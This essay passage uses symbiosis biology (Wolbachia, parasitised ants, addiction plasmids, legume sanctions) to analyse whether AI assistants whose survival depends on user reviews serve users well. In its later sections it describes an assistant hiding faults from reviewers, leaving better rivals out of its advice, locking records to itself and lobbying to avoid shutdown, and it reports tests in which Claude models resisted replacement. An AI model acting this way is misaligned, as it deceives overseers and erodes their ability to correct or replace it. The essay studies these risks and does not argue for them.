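Ana's life followed the same pattern. It rated 6 before she had the assistant and 5 with it, and would rate 3 if she lost it. An assistant could gain users in this way by making life harder for people who don't have one. If it answered letters from other assistants at once and letters from people without assistants last, those people would have good reason to sign up, even if everyone had been better off before anyone had an assistant.

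If only a fifth of males carried the bacterium, an uninfected female would average 91 young, more than the infected female's 80. On these figures, and if every egg of an infected mother inherits the bacterium, the infection becomes more common only once about 44 per cent of flies carry it. A symbiont that does its host no harm can start spreading when far fewer hosts carry it. *The facultative intracellular symbiont Lariskella is neutral for lifetime fitness* describes such a symbiont in a plant-feeding bug. It neither helps nor harms its carriers over their lives, and it spreads by causing the eggs of uninfected females to fail.

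Supporters of shared fate can reasonably reply that, in the same Californian flies, the bacterium seems to have become more helpful to the females that carry it. Weeks and colleagues collected flies in 2002 and 2004, cured some from each line with an antibiotic, and compared how many eggs the infected and cured females laid. In earlier studies, infected females had laid about 19 per cent fewer eggs than uninfected ones, but in the 2004 flies they laid about 10 per cent more. Flies descended from a 1988 collection still laid fewer eggs when infected. When the researchers bred each strain of the bacterium into the other's host line, the egg counts depended on the strain rather than the host line, so the bacterium itself had changed in less than 20 years, or about 200 fly generations.

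The change is less clear in wild flies. Infected females caught in 1988 and 1989 laid on average 0.92 times as many eggs as uninfected ones. Carrington, Lipkowitz and colleagues (2011), in *A Re-Examination of Wolbachia-Induced Cytoplasmic Incompatibility in California Drosophila simulans*, put the ratio at 0.98 for flies caught in 2008, with a margin of error from 0.85 to 1.15. By 2008, the infection no longer had a detectable cost in the wild, though it had no detectable benefit.

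Critics can accept all of this, because the bacterium went on killing eggs. Weeks and colleagues found that about 92 per cent of eggs still died when young infected males mated with uninfected females, with no detectable change since 1988. Selection between compatible strains favours whichever one gives its own hosts more infected young. Killing other females' eggs doesn't directly affect that, so this selection doesn't directly act against it. Carrington and colleagues later found signs that newer strains kill somewhat fewer eggs, perhaps as a by-product of other changes. They found no sign that the flies had evolved resistance, despite strong and continuous selection for it. Shared fate had improved egg-laying by infected females, the one thing the bacterium depended on, but had done little for other flies.

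### Hosts that live too well

A host's lifespan is an unreliable measure of its welfare, even if it seems safer than egg counts, because a parasite can lengthen its host's life while reducing its ability to reproduce. Reproduction uses resources that an animal could otherwise use to stay alive, so a parasite that sterilises its host can help it live longer and house the parasite for longer. Beros, Lenhart and colleagues (2021), in *Extreme lifespan extension in tapeworm-infected ant workers*, cite several such cases, including mosquitoes that lay fewer eggs but survive better when they carry the malaria parasite.

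Their own study concerns a small ant, *Temnothorax nylanderi*, whose colonies live inside acorns and sticks on the forest floor. Workers pick up a tapeworm as larvae, when nest-mates feed them its eggs. The tapeworm can mature only inside a woodpecker, so it has to wait in the ant until a woodpecker breaks open the nest.

Beros and colleagues marked workers in nearly 60 colonies, about half of which contained infected ants, and checked on them every ten days for three years. By the end, 52 of the 98 infected workers were still alive, while all of their marked uninfected nest-mates were dead. Infected workers survived for 842 days on average, compared with 296 for uninfected workers that began the study as young nurses and 254 for those that began as foragers. The infected workers survived about as well as the queens, which can live for two decades.

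Infected workers also mostly sit still among the brood, and their nest-mates groom, feed and carry them more than they do the queen. The infected ants did not beg for this attention. In an experiment, workers took more interest in glass beads coated with chemicals from the body surfaces of infected nest-mates than in beads coated with chemicals from healthy ones.

The parasite seems to harm the rest of the colony. Uninfected workers that lived with infected ones died at 1.37 times the rate of workers in colonies without the parasite. Their metabolic rate, weight and fat showed no sign of strain from overwork, so the cause remains unknown. The harm to the colony as a whole looks modest, since parasitised colonies in the field produce as many offspring as others. Unlike a sterilised host, an infected worker can still develop ovaries if the queen disappears.

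Beros and colleagues think the infected ants' long, quiet lives in the nest probably help the tapeworm reach a woodpecker, but nobody has shown that the tapeworm lengthens the ants' lives for this reason. Infected ants are also less likely to flee when something disturbs the nest. If they are right, the tapeworm depends on the ant's survival for years, and the ant looks better cared for than its sisters until a woodpecker eats it.

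In a related case, the host's extra life closely matches the parasite's needs. Beani, Dallai and colleagues (2021), in *A Strepsipteran parasite extends the lifespan of workers in a social wasp*, studied paper wasps with an insect parasite that has to survive the winter inside its host to infect the next generation of larvae. Worker wasps usually live for a few weeks, but two-thirds of those that carried a female parasite lived through the winter, as future queens do, and they did no work for their colony.

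An assistant that depended on Ana's health and calm could produce a similar result. It could arrange her meals, protect her sleep and turn away anyone who upset her, until Ana no longer left the house and her sister did all her errands. Every measurement of Ana's health might improve. The review wouldn't include her sister's exhaustion because her sister isn't the assistant's user.

### Addiction

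A symbiont can also persist by making its loss fatal to the host. The best-known examples are plasmids, small pieces of DNA inside bacteria that pass to daughter cells when the bacterium divides. Some plasmids carry genes for a poison and its antidote, called a toxin-antitoxin system. As long as the plasmid is present, the cell makes both and is unharmed. The poison is long-lived, but the antidote breaks down quickly, so the cell has to keep making it.

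When the cell divides, one daughter may fail to inherit the plasmid. That daughter can make neither the poison nor the antidote, but it starts with some of each from the parent cell. Suppose it has twice as much antidote as poison, the antidote halves every hour, and the poison halves every day. After three hours, only an eighth of the antidote remains, but more than nine-tenths of the poison does. The cell now has nearly four times as much poison as antidote, and it dies.

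The plasmid doesn't have to be useful for this to work. A cell that never had it would be healthy, but one that loses it dies, leaving more room for cells that still carry it. In terms of Ana's life, the plasmid only lowers the 3 and does nothing to raise her 5 above the original 6.

In *Bodo saltans (Kinetoplastida) is dependent on a novel Paracaedibacter-like endosymbiont*, Midha, Rigden and colleagues (2021) suspect that a bacterium does something similar to its host, *Bodo saltans*, a single-celled organism that eats other bacteria in lakes and seas. Each *Bodo* cell houses 3 to 10 of these bacteria next to its nucleus. The researchers found little in the bacterium's genome that could help the host. It lacks the genes to make most of the amino acids and vitamins that *Bodo* needs, and has 81 genes for moving substances across its membrane, many of them for importing nutrients. The genome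 also contains three sets of genes that look like toxin-antitoxin systems, and all three are active.

The researchers then tried to remove the symbiont with the antibiotic rifampicin. The drug could also have starved *Bodo* by killing the bacteria it eats, so they supplied resistant prey. Even so, *Bodo* numbers fell sharply within 24 hours. The same dose had no significant effect on two related organisms without symbionts, or on a third whose symbiont supplies it with nutrients. A second antibiotic, streptomycin, also harmed *Bodo* but not the relative with the nutritional symbiont.

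These controls make it unlikely that *Bodo* starved or that the drugs are poisonous to organisms of its kind. They don't show that the symbiont's toxins killed it. The researchers inferred what the toxin genes do from the genes' arrangement and resemblance to known genes, and didn't disable them in the experiment. *Bodo* might instead have adapted to its symbiont until it could no longer function alone, or might receive some benefit from it that the genome doesn't reveal. Midha and colleagues offer addiction as a hypothesis, and write that biologists did not yet know of any bacterial symbiont that makes its host dependent in this way.

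Better evidence exists for a related mechanism in *Caedibacter*, a symbiont of the single-celled *Paramecium*. Some of the bacteria in a host form particles that the host releases into the water, where they kill any *Paramecium* without the symbiont but leave carriers unharmed. *Caedibacter* can also help its host grow, so the same bacterium can both benefit its host and make living without it dangerous.

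In Ana's case, the poison might be disorder in her records and bills, and the antidote the assistant's daily attention to it. Suppose the assistant files her records in a form that only it can read and moves her bills onto a schedule that only it can follow. She notices nothing while the service runs. If the company ends the service, the help stops the same day, but the disorder lasts for months. Neither the designer nor the assistant has to intend this. If customers cancel less often when leaving would expose them to such disorder, versions of the assistant that happen to create it will last longer.

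### Dependence without clear gain

Hosts can also come to depend on a symbiont that has no poison, simply by adapting to its presence. Biologists usually measure how much a host needs its symbiont by removing it and seeing what happens. The loss they observe has two parts:

loss on removal = gain from the symbiont + dependence

Both parts compare the host with one that never had the symbiont. Ana would lose 2 points if the company removed her assistant, but she is already 1 point worse off than if she had never had it (a gain of −1), and removing it would leave her 3 points worse off than if she had never had it (a dependence of 3).

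The biologist Kwang Jeon watched dependence develop in the laboratory, as Sørensen, Lowe and colleagues (2019) recount in *The role of exploitation in the establishment of mutualistic microbial symbioses*. Rod-shaped bacteria had accidentally infected a culture of amoebae, and Jeon kept the two together for five years. At first, the infected amoebae were smaller, grew more slowly and coped worse with hunger, and some died. Five years later, they grew normally, although they carried as many bacteria as before. Jeon then exchanged nuclei between these amoebae and amoebae of the original kind, and found that a nucleus from the infected line could no longer survive without the bacteria.

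Sørensen and colleagues call the result a mutualism, but the growth they describe is only normal, the same as before the infection. By that measure, the amoebae had recovered from the harm but gained little or nothing beyond that, and they could no longer live alone.

Hosts seem to depend more on symbionts they inherit than on those they acquire from elsewhere. In *The evolution of host-symbiont dependence*, Fisher, Henry and colleagues (2017) gathered experiments on 106 partnerships between bacteria and hosts that included insects, plants, fungi and worms. Removing an inherited symbiont reduced the host's fitness, measured for example by growth or number of young, by 52 per cent on average, compared with 21 per cent for symbionts acquired from elsewhere. The loss was largest, at 61 per cent, when the inherited symbiont supplied nutrients.

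Critics see this as a problem for their opponents, because inheritance is supposed to make symbionts benign, yet hosts suffer most when they lose inherited ones. But Fisher and colleagues measured the whole loss on removal, which they call dependence, and their figures can't separate real benefit from addiction. Much of the loss may be real benefit. An aphid that loses its *Buchnera*, for instance, loses amino acids it could never have obtained from its food. The sample also leans towards benefit, because Fisher and colleagues included only symbionts that somebody had reported to be helpful, and left out bacteria that manipulate reproduction. A comparison between species also can't show that inheritance caused the difference in dependence. There are exceptions too, such as giant tubeworms, which cannot live without bacteria that each generation acquires from the sea.

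Dependence by itself is therefore poor evidence of exploitation, and sometimes the exploiter becomes dependent. *Paramecium bursaria* keeps green algae inside its cell and lives partly on the sugar they make, though the algae would grow faster outside. Minter, Lowe and colleagues (2018), in *Variation and asymmetry in host-symbiont dependence in a microbial symbiosis*, separated five such pairs and found that three of the hosts, but only one of the algae, could not sustain growth alone. The two pairs in which both partners could live alone also tended to grow faster together, and the host that died without its algae grew slowest with them. This pattern may be an accident, since there were only five pairs and some had spent decades in laboratories.

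Supporters can also take some encouragement from evolutionary history, because a partnership can benefit both sides even if it began badly or the host can't leave. Sørensen and colleagues cite a reconstruction of the ancestry of 42 helpful bacterial symbionts, which inferred that 32 of them began as parasites. Some parasitic worms need *Wolbachia* to survive and reproduce, as *An Evolutionary Weakness* describes.

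An experiment with M13, a close relative of the virus f1, shows how hard it can be to tell whether a virus harms or helps its host. Shapiro, Williams and Turner (2016), in *Evolution of parasitism and mutualism between filamentous phage M13 and Escherichia coli*, expected M13 to burden its bacterial host. But in the small wells where they grew their cultures, infected bacteria grew faster and more densely than uninfected ones, so the virus was helpful from the start.

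They transferred the cultures to fresh wells 20 times, with 18 populations in each treatment. In three of the treatments, the virus and the bacteria could evolve together. One of these received no new hosts. In the other two, uninfected bacteria of the original strain made up 1 per cent or 50 per cent of the culture at each transfer. In a fourth treatment, the researchers moved only the virus and gave it entirely new hosts at each transfer. In a fifth, the bacteria evolved without any virus.

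Taken together, the bacteria that had evolved alongside the virus grew significantly faster than those that had evolved without it, and the populations with 1 per cent new hosts did best. Shapiro and colleagues then put the viruses from these cultures into the original strain of bacteria. There the viruses no longer helped but slowed the bacteria's growth, and the cultures ended up less dense than they would have been with no virus. Viruses that had infected only new hosts did not have these effects, although the usual theory predicts that they would become the most harmful.

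Shapiro and colleagues suggest that the bacteria evolved a tolerance for the virus, which let the virus develop traits that would hurt a host without that tolerance. If so, anyone who examined only the adapted hosts would have missed the harm. But the case doesn't clearly show dependence, because the researchers couldn't remove the virus from the evolved bacteria without also disrupting their growth, and so couldn't test how they would fare without it. The adapted hosts also grew faster than bacteria that had never had the virus. Similarly, Ana could benefit from an assistant that had adapted to her over several years, while the same assistant harmed a neighbour who had just started using it.

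The treatment without new hosts came closest to pure shared fate, and there the virus seems to have disappeared from 15 of the 18 populations. Resistance in the bacteria might explain this, but the virus can also fail to reach some daughter cells. Shapiro and colleagues calculated that even a helpful virus could die out this way when more than 90 per cent of daughter cells inherit it. A symbiont that helps its host may still not last if it isn't passed on reliably enough, so selection for persistence can favour something like the plasmid's poison even among symbionts that are already useful.

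The same pressure could weaken the threat behind Ana's review. If the company ends her assistant while her life is at 5, she drops to 3, at least until a replacement learns how to help her. A reviewer who cares about her will hesitate to do that, and will hesitate more if another year of reliance means she would drop to 1. The reviewer could more easily end an assistant that had spent that year teaching her to manage her own money and encouraging her to see her friends, because her life would stay at 7 without it.

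## The views that rely on user choice and sanctions, or on an AI with no stake in continuing

A reviewer who can't bring herself to shut down Ana's assistant has little control over it. Some biologists and economists would let Ana decide instead. They think partners stay helpful because those they serve can choose between them and cut off the ones that don't help. Some AI safety researchers object to using the threat of shutdown at all. They would rather build an assistant that doesn't mind being shut down, because one that minds has reasons to prevent it.

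### Plants that cut off unhelpful bacteria

Peas, soybeans and other legumes get nitrogen from soil bacteria called rhizobia. The bacteria enter the roots, multiply inside small swellings called nodules, and fix nitrogen from the air, which means turning it into a form the plant can use. The plant feeds them in return. Each plant picks up its rhizobia from the soil rather than inheriting them, and usually picks up several strains at once. The shared-fate view therefore predicts that some strains will stop fixing nitrogen. Fixing it takes a lot of energy, and a strain that stopped could spend that energy on its own growth while the other strains kept the plant alive.

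Kiers, Rousseau and colleagues (2003), in *Host sanctions and the legume–rhizobium mutualism*, tested what happens to bacteria that stop helping their host plant. They took a strain that normally fixes nitrogen for soybeans and replaced the air around it with argon and oxygen, so that it had no nitrogen to fix. They did this to whole plants, to half of a plant's roots, and to single nodules. The smaller scales matter because a plant with no nitrogen at all may be too weak to feed any bacteria, whereas a plant with one idle nodule can still feed them. The idle bacteria reproduced about half as successfully as working ones. The plants may have penalised them by letting less oxygen into their nodules.

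The plants penalised these bacteria for failing to deliver, even though the bacteria hadn't turned selfish. Because the penalty applies whatever the cause of the failure, it is hard to escape by sending false signals. But a good partner in bad circumstances also loses support, just as Ana's assistant would if she did badly in a review because she was ill.

A plant would do better still if it could keep bad strains out. Westhoek, Field and colleagues (2017), in *Policing the legume-Rhizobium symbiosis*, tested whether peas can do this. They disabled one gene in a helpful strain, which stopped it from fixing nitrogen but left it otherwise the same. They then gave peas the working and disabled strains in ratios of 1 to 10, 1 to 1 and 10 to 1. The working strain's share of the nodules matched its share of the mixture almost exactly, so the peas had not discriminated at entry. But they did discriminate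 later, and after three weeks nodules with the disabled strain averaged about 0.5 square millimetres in area, compared with 1.2 for nodules with the working strain.

Peas can't choose bacteria in advance by how well they fix nitrogen, because the bacteria start fixing it only once they are inside a nodule. Westhoek and colleagues expect sanctions to evolve rather than advance choice wherever one partner can't judge the other until the service begins.

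Whether pea plants penalise a strain of rhizobia also depends on which other strains they have. Underwood, Jorrin and colleagues (2026), in *Pea plants conditionally sanction less effectively fixing rhizobia*, used a good strain, a useless one and a third that fixed nitrogen at about 30 per cent of the normal rate. The plants penalised the third strain when they also had the good one, but not when their only other partner was the useless one. When a good and a useless strain shared a nodule, the plants couldn't single out the useless one and treated the whole nodule as a poor performer.

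It is less certain that these penalties drive bad strains out of the soil. In pea nodules, the bacteria that fix nitrogen cannot reproduce, but other bacteria there can. After 28 days, the penalty had reduced the number of nitrogen fixers and made the reproducing bacteria smaller, but not fewer. Underwood and colleagues cite earlier work in which the number of living bacteria had fallen sharply by day 56, so the penalty may be slow to take effect. But Westhoek and colleagues mention a soybean study in which a strain that could not fix nitrogen had lost no reproductive success after five weeks. They suggest growing plants in the same soil for several generations to see how quickly such a strain disappears.

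Chen, Raisin and colleagues (2025), in *Inhibition of rhizobial cheaters by the host Medicago truncatula*, used both argon and a disabled strain to show that a relative of alfalfa imposes sanctions, as peas and soybeans do. The plants cut back the functions that support the bacteria and activated some of their defences against disease.

### Why hosts keep their microbes on a leash

A legume can deal with its bacteria one nodule at a time, but an animal's gut holds hundreds or thousands of strains mixed together. In *The evolution of the host microbiome as an ecosystem on a leash*, Foster, Schluter and colleagues (2017) argue that shared fate does little to make these strains helpful. If a gut bacterium makes a vitamin for its host and grows 1 per cent more slowly as a result, every strain benefits from the healthier host, but only the vitamin maker is slowed. In a simulation that the paper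 reproduces, a strain with a 1 per cent growth advantage displaced its rival within days.

Most gut bacteria are nevertheless harmless or useful. Foster and colleagues attribute this largely to control by the host. A single microbe can hardly affect the whole community, but the host can, and it benefits from doing so. Hosts limit which microbes get in, keep them away from vulnerable tissue, monitor what they do, and feed or attack particular kinds. Some of these controls seem to use a lot of the host's resources. Corals, for example, release 20 to 45 per cent of the products of photosynthesis as mucus, which houses their microbes and probably helps to control them.

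They recommend judging a microbe by what it does rather than by its strain, because a helpful strain can evolve to become harmful. The same advice would apply to an AI assistant that has been updated since it earned its good reputation. But controlling microbes based on what they do can also fail. Some strains of *Salmonella*, for example, thrive in the inflammation that the gut uses against harmful microbes.

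The argument also offers a reason why *Wolbachia* manipulates its hosts so successfully. Manipulation uses resources, so in a crowded gut, neighbours that put everything into growth would outcompete a manipulative strain. *Wolbachia* avoids that competition by living inside its host's cells. By this reasoning, Ana has more to fear from an assistant without rivals. But competition alone won't protect her, because help that uses resources also puts an assistant at a disadvantage. Competition works in her favour only if she, or someone acting for her, can reward help enough to outweigh that disadvantage.

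Sharp and Foster (2022), in *Host control and the evolution of cooperation in host microbiomes*, model this idea mathematically. Microbes can put resources into helping their host, and hosts can put resources into favouring helpful microbes. Without host control, cooperation collapsed when microbes went through many generations in one host lifetime, because helpers kept losing to faster-growing rivals. With it, the extra generations made cooperation more stable because host control had more time to take effect. Developers also replace AI models many times in a user's life, and that turnover could work for or against users in the same way.

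Host control and cooperation both disappeared when microbes could keep the trait that the host monitored but stop providing the help that normally came with it. Control could also collapse when no new microbes arrived from outside. By then all the microbes were helpful, so hosts gained nothing by spending resources on control. The hosts lost the ability to control microbes, and cooperation disappeared too.

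Something similar may have happened to crops. *The Impacts of Domestication and Breeding on Nitrogen Fixation Symbiosis in Legumes* describes a test of six soybean varieties spanning 60 years of breeding. When given a mixture of good and bad rhizobia, the older varieties produced more seed than the newer ones and favoured the good strains more strongly, possibly because modern crops grow in soil so rich in nitrogen that a plant loses little by tolerating bad partners. Another study compared 31 cultivated and 17 wild soybeans and found that the cultivated ones got more nitrogen from their bacteria. But it tested them with single strains rather than a mixture, so it provides little evidence of whether they can tell good partners from bad. Ana may likewise stop checking her assistant if it serves her well for ten years.

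### When spreading to new hosts favours help

According to the case for shared fate, new customers are a danger because they let an assistant prosper while Ana suffers. Shapiro and Turner (2014), in *The impact of transmission mode on the evolution of benefits*, show that spreading to new hosts can instead favor helpful symbionts if those hosts prefer them.

Their model has infected and uninfected hosts, with more uninfected ones arriving from outside. An infected host passes the symbiont to a fraction p of its offspring, and the symbiont can also infect uninfected hosts. A more helpful strain gives its hosts more offspring. If hosts are choosy, it also finds it easier to infect new ones. In simplified notation, the strength of selection for a little more help is

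p × F + k × U

where F is the room left for the host population to grow, U is the number of uninfected hosts, and k is how much a little more help raises the rate of new infections. If hosts have no preference, k is zero. If they prefer unhelpful strains, it is negative.

Raising p gives a symbiont a greater share in its host's offspring, but it also leaves fewer uninfected hosts to do any choosing. Suppose F is 0.02 throughout, and U is 0.3 when all offspring inherit the symbiont and 0.5 when half do. These invented figures give the following strengths of selection:

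| What new hosts prefer | All offspring inherit | Half inherit |
|---|---|---|
| No preference (k = 0) | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Helpful strains (k = 0.1) | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| Unhelpful strains (k = −0.1) | −0.01 | −0.04 |

If new hosts have no preference, full inheritance doubles the selection pressure to help, as supporters of shared fate would expect. If they choose well, it slightly reduces that pressure. If they choose badly, selection works against help with or without inheritance, but inheritance limits the damage. Much of the disagreement between shared fate and partner choice therefore depends on how well new users choose.

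This formula gives the strength of selection, not the level of help at which evolution stops. In the detailed version of the model with partner choice, helping a host leaves a symbiont with fewer offspring to infect others. In that version, more inheritance weakened selection for help but raised the final level of help. If symbionts reached the physical limit of what they could provide before they reached that level, more inheritance would slow evolution without changing the outcome. Choosier hosts ended up with more help regardless of how many new hosts arrived.

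In another version of the model, where symbionts help by consuming their host's waste, inheritance could change the outcome. The symbionts evolved to consume either as much waste as possible or as little as possible, depending on where they started, and less inheritance widened the range of starting points from which they evolved to help. Shapiro and Turner knew of no natural partnership that combined partner choice with direct inheritance, and they point out that this may simply be because a host can't choose a partner it inherits. Their model keeps the hosts' choosiness fixed and allows only one symbiont per host, so it doesn't cover hosts that become less choosy or several assistants competing for Ana's evenings.

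### Switching, audits and withdrawal

The strongest version of this view for AI would let companies compete freely for customers and try to make sure that helpful assistants win. Ana could try several assistants and take her records with her when she switched. Independent auditors would look for harm she couldn't see, such as a gradual loss of friends among thousands of users. If a version harmed one user, a regulator could withdraw it from everyone to protect the rest.

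None of this requires the assistant to want to continue. If Ana leaves, the company loses her subscription, so it has an incentive to build a better assistant. Selection would also favour better versions as long as the choices of users, auditors and regulators reflected how much good each version did.

Some services are easy to judge from experience. Cleaner fish eat parasites off their client fish but sometimes bite healthy tissue instead. Westhoek and colleagues note that clients can choose well between cleaners because they deal with them repeatedly and remember the service. Ana can judge her assistant's travel bookings in the same way. But if the assistant slowly makes her less able to manage money, she is in a worse position than a pea plant, because the plant responds to the nitrogen it receives, which is what it needs, while Ana may respond to how pleasant the conversations are. If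 users choose the most flattering assistant and flattery harms them, k is negative.

Clients also differ in whether they can leave. *Levels of cooperation increase during interactions with iterated decision-making* describes how clients that can visit several cleaning stations typically swim off after a cleaner bites them, while those with only one station typically chase the cleaner. A client with more parasites has more to gain from staying. Ana may be like that client if she depends on her assistant so heavily that even a bad one seems better than none.

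Suppose Ana's life scores 5 each quarter with her current assistant. A rival would raise it to 7, but would need two quarters to learn how to help her, and her life would be at 3 during that time. If she adds up her quarterly scores, she breaks even after a year, because 3 + 3 + 7 + 7 = 20, the same as four quarters at 5. If deeper dependence on her old assistant lowers her life to 1 during the change, she needs a year and a half. If her old assistant has to hand over her records in a usable form, so that the change takes only one quarter at 3, she needs half a year. A rule about records could therefore discipline an assistant as much as a better review would.

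Leaving also helps only if a better assistant is available. The peas tolerated a middling strain when the only alternative was useless, and Ana might sensibly stay with her assistant if every other one on the market used the same tricks to hold her attention. If one company supplied the conversation and another managed her calendar, she might not know which was harming her. Dropping both would penalise the helpful one too, as happened to the helpful bacteria in the mixed nodules.

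Auditors could make it riskier for an assistant to deceive its user, but users don't always want a system withdrawn. Some campaigned to keep OpenAI's GPT-4o, for example. If users objected to a withdrawal, someone would have to decide whether to overrule them, even though their choices were supposed to keep the system honest.

### Incentives leave an agent's goals alone

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes incentive methods for controlling an AI system. These leave the agent's goals as they are and arrange its circumstances so that serving its principal is also a good way to pursue those goals. He distinguishes them from motivation selection, which shapes the agent's goals themselves.

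Ana's quarterly review is an incentive method if her assistant already wants to continue. It gives the assistant a reason to help her without making it care about her. Internal coupling is closer to motivation selection because it changes what the agent's reward depends on. An incentive works only while someone can deliver the promised reward or penalty, so a system powerful enough to secure its own future would no longer need Ana's good review.

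The assistant's goals matter when its interests differ from Ana's. Suppose the company develops a new assistant that would raise her welfare from 5 to 8. The tie rewards the old assistant for helping Ana only while she stays with it, so it gains nothing from an improvement that requires replacing it. If it values continuing, it has a reason to leave the new product out of its advice, make her records hard to transfer, or warn the reviewer that a change would upset her.

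An assistant that cared only about Ana could also have reasons to resist being replaced. If it believed the new assistant would serve her less well, it could try to stay in service to protect her, even if it placed no value on its own survival. If the company was right about the new assistant, resisting would be a mistake, and Ana would want the company to be able to correct it.

### Indifference to shutdown

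Corrigibility researchers try to design AI systems that accept correction and shutdown even when their other goals give them reason to resist. In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues examined one proposal, which adjusts the value an agent places on being shut down so that the agent has nothing to gain by preventing or causing shutdown.

Suppose an assistant expects a score of 80, by its own measure, if it keeps running and 20 if the company shuts it down. With a 30 per cent chance of shutdown, its expected score is

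0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × 20 = 62

The assistant could reduce the chance of shutdown to 10 per cent by hiding a fault from the reviewer, which would raise its expected score by 12 points to 74. If the designers add 60 points to the shutdown outcome, the assistant's expected score is 80 whether or not it hides the fault, so it gains nothing by hiding it.

The correction has to be exact. If the designers add 70 points, shutdown is worth 90, more than continuing, and the assistant has a reason to fail its review on purpose. Even an exact correction gives the assistant no reason to keep its off switch working, so it might disable the switch if that were convenient. Soares and colleagues recognised that indifference alone was not enough.

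Indifference to continuing also removes the incentive that Ana's review depends on. An assistant that places no value on running for another quarter gains nothing by improving Ana's sleep or by lying about it. A designer who wants the threat of non-renewal to influence an assistant has to give up the indifference that would make the assistant safe to replace.

Repeated reviews could also gradually replace indifferent assistants with ones that want to continue. For example, a company might start with 1,000 assistants, half of which don't mind being shut down and half of which do and lobby their reviewers. If 85 per cent of the indifferent ones and 90 per cent of the lobbyists pass each quarter, and the company fills vacancies by copying survivors, the lobbyists will make up about three-quarters of the total after five years. To keep its assistants indifferent, the company would need to test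 for indifference separately, or stop using renewals to choose which versions to copy.

### Whether language models value continuing

The evidence from current models is mixed. In Anthropic's staged tests, some Claude models resisted replacement, though Claude Opus 4 strongly preferred ethical means such as arguing its case. Anthropic has also interviewed models before retiring them. Claude Sonnet 3.6 was broadly neutral about its retirement. Claude Opus 3 said it was "at peace" with being retired but hoped that its "spark" would survive in future models.

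A model's answers in an interview are weak evidence of what it would do to avoid shutdown. Anthropic warns that the interview setting and the model's trust in the company can bias those answers. The tests may overstate what a model would do, since they leave it fewer options than a routine renewal usually would.

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) offers one possible explanation for such behaviour. A language model first learns to predict a huge body of text, which requires it to imitate many kinds of characters. Further training then refines one of these characters, the assistant that users talk to. On this view, an assistant may show attitudes that nobody rewarded, because those attitudes fit the character.

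Marks and colleagues cite a test in which researchers started Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with a phrase about hiding a secret goal. The model continued the text with the goal of making paperclips, a stock example in stories about dangerous AI. Marks and colleagues find it very implausible that training had encouraged that particular goal. A model might likewise resist shutdown because many fictional machines do. This wouldn't make the behaviour harmless, because a model imitating a character determined to survive may still act to survive.

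They suggest adding stories to the training data about AI systems that are comfortable with being turned off, an attitude that is rare in fiction. The aim is for the model to learn indifference to shutdown as part of its character, so that no one has to calculate the right number of points. But they are unsure how much of a model's behaviour its character explains. If the model has goals separate from its character's, a character that is content to be turned off might not make the model safe to switch off.

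### Keeping the weights

Anthropic has also tried to reduce what a model stands to lose by promising to keep the weights of retired models. It presents this partly as a safety measure, because a model may have less reason to resist a retirement that doesn't destroy it. Like an incentive method, the promise changes a model's circumstances, not its goals, but it works by weakening an unwanted incentive.

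Suppose an assistant values the survival of its weights at 90 and its place with Ana at 10. If failing the review means deletion, an action that raises its chance of renewal by 20 percentage points is worth 20. If the company keeps the weights either way, the same action is worth only 2. If the action requires giving up 5, the assistant would take it under threat of deletion but not if its weights were safe. This is true whether the action is deceiving the reviewer or helping Ana, so a promise to keep the weights makes shared fate both less dangerous and less useful.

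The effect depends on what the system values. Preserving its weights would do little to reassure an assistant that identified with its private memories of Ana, as Hendrycks's account of survival allows. Anthropic's promise also lasts only as long as the company does. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, relays the concern that this could make the models' fate depend on Anthropic's, and suggests arranging for others to take over the weights if the company closes. Otherwise, a model that valued its weights would have a stake in Anthropic's survival, and so perhaps in Ana continuing to pay the company, whether or not she was doing well.

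### Suleyman's objection

Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI work, thinks it is dangerous to train a system to regard its own welfare as important. In *A warning about 'model welfare'* (Suleyman, 2026), he says AI systems have no feelings or innate preferences. He objects to the constitution Anthropic uses in training Claude because it describes Claude's moral status as uncertain. He argues that a system trained this way could come to act as though it were entitled to freedoms and protections, and that controlling it "may well be impossible".

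Suleyman repeated the objection in a podcast interview that TechSpot's *Anthropic wants to protect its AI's feelings* (2026) reported in December. He said Microsoft would not adopt comparable measures, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft's Suleyman Says Claude Welfare Training Could Make Model Harder to Control* (2026).

Suleyman's argument counts against Ana's kind of review in two ways, though he doesn't discuss such reviews himself. If today's systems have no preferences of their own, the threat of non-renewal gives them no incentive to help. If a company trains them to value continuing so that the threat will work, it creates the sort of system he fears. His objection applies less to keeping a retired model's weights, which a company can do without telling the model that it deserves to survive.

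Marks and colleagues at Anthropic warn that training an assistant to deny that it has moral status could backfire. The model might learn to play a character that believes it deserves moral consideration but has to lie about it, and perhaps resents the company for making it lie. They would treat the assistant as if it had moral status, whether or not it does, and try to make it genuinely comfortable with how people use it.

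Suleyman would probably agree with Marks and colleagues that an assistant should let people switch it off, but they disagree about which training would achieve that. One could test this by training otherwise identical models to deny moral status, to treat it as uncertain, or to say nothing about it, and then comparing how they respond to replacement. The test would need to measure what the models do rather than what they say, since a model trained to deny having interests might also deny wanting to continue.

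### Where concern for users would come from

Supporters of shared fate can fairly reply that an assistant that doesn't mind being switched off may not mind what happens to Ana either. Yoshida and Man's uncoupled agents maintained their own energy levels but let their partners starve, because nothing linked their partners' state to their own. An agent with nothing at stake needs some other source of concern for its users.

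The assistant's reason to help could come from training that rewards it for serving Ana's considered preferences, from a character that cares about people, or from a link between her state and its reward. But tying its persistence to her welfare was meant to make it helpful even if its designers couldn't give it good values. Designers who could do that reliably would hardly need the tie, and if they can't, removing the assistant's stake in continuing removes one of its remaining reasons to help.

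The best answer is that an AI's indifference to continuing makes mistakes easier to correct. If an indifferent assistant turns out to have poor values, Ana can leave it and the company can replace it without a struggle. An assistant with equally poor values and a strong wish to continue may help her while that is the easiest way to survive, but it has a reason to resist when someone discovers the problem.

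User choice could then supply some of the missing pressure, because the company would want to keep Ana as a customer. The assistant would have no stake in its own survival, so this arrangement wouldn't give it a reason to resist replacement. But the company would still earn money for as long as Ana stayed, and it could train even an assistant indifferent to its own survival to make leaving difficult.

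## Whether the AI can persist by routes that bypass the user's welfare

A company that loses a customer can sell the same assistant to someone else. Suppose a considerate version of the assistant keeps all 1,000 of its users and gains no new ones. A neglectful version loses 200 of its 1,000 users, but the company puts the money it saves into advertising and brings in 300 more. The neglectful version ends up with 1,100 users, even if all of them would be better off with the considerate one.

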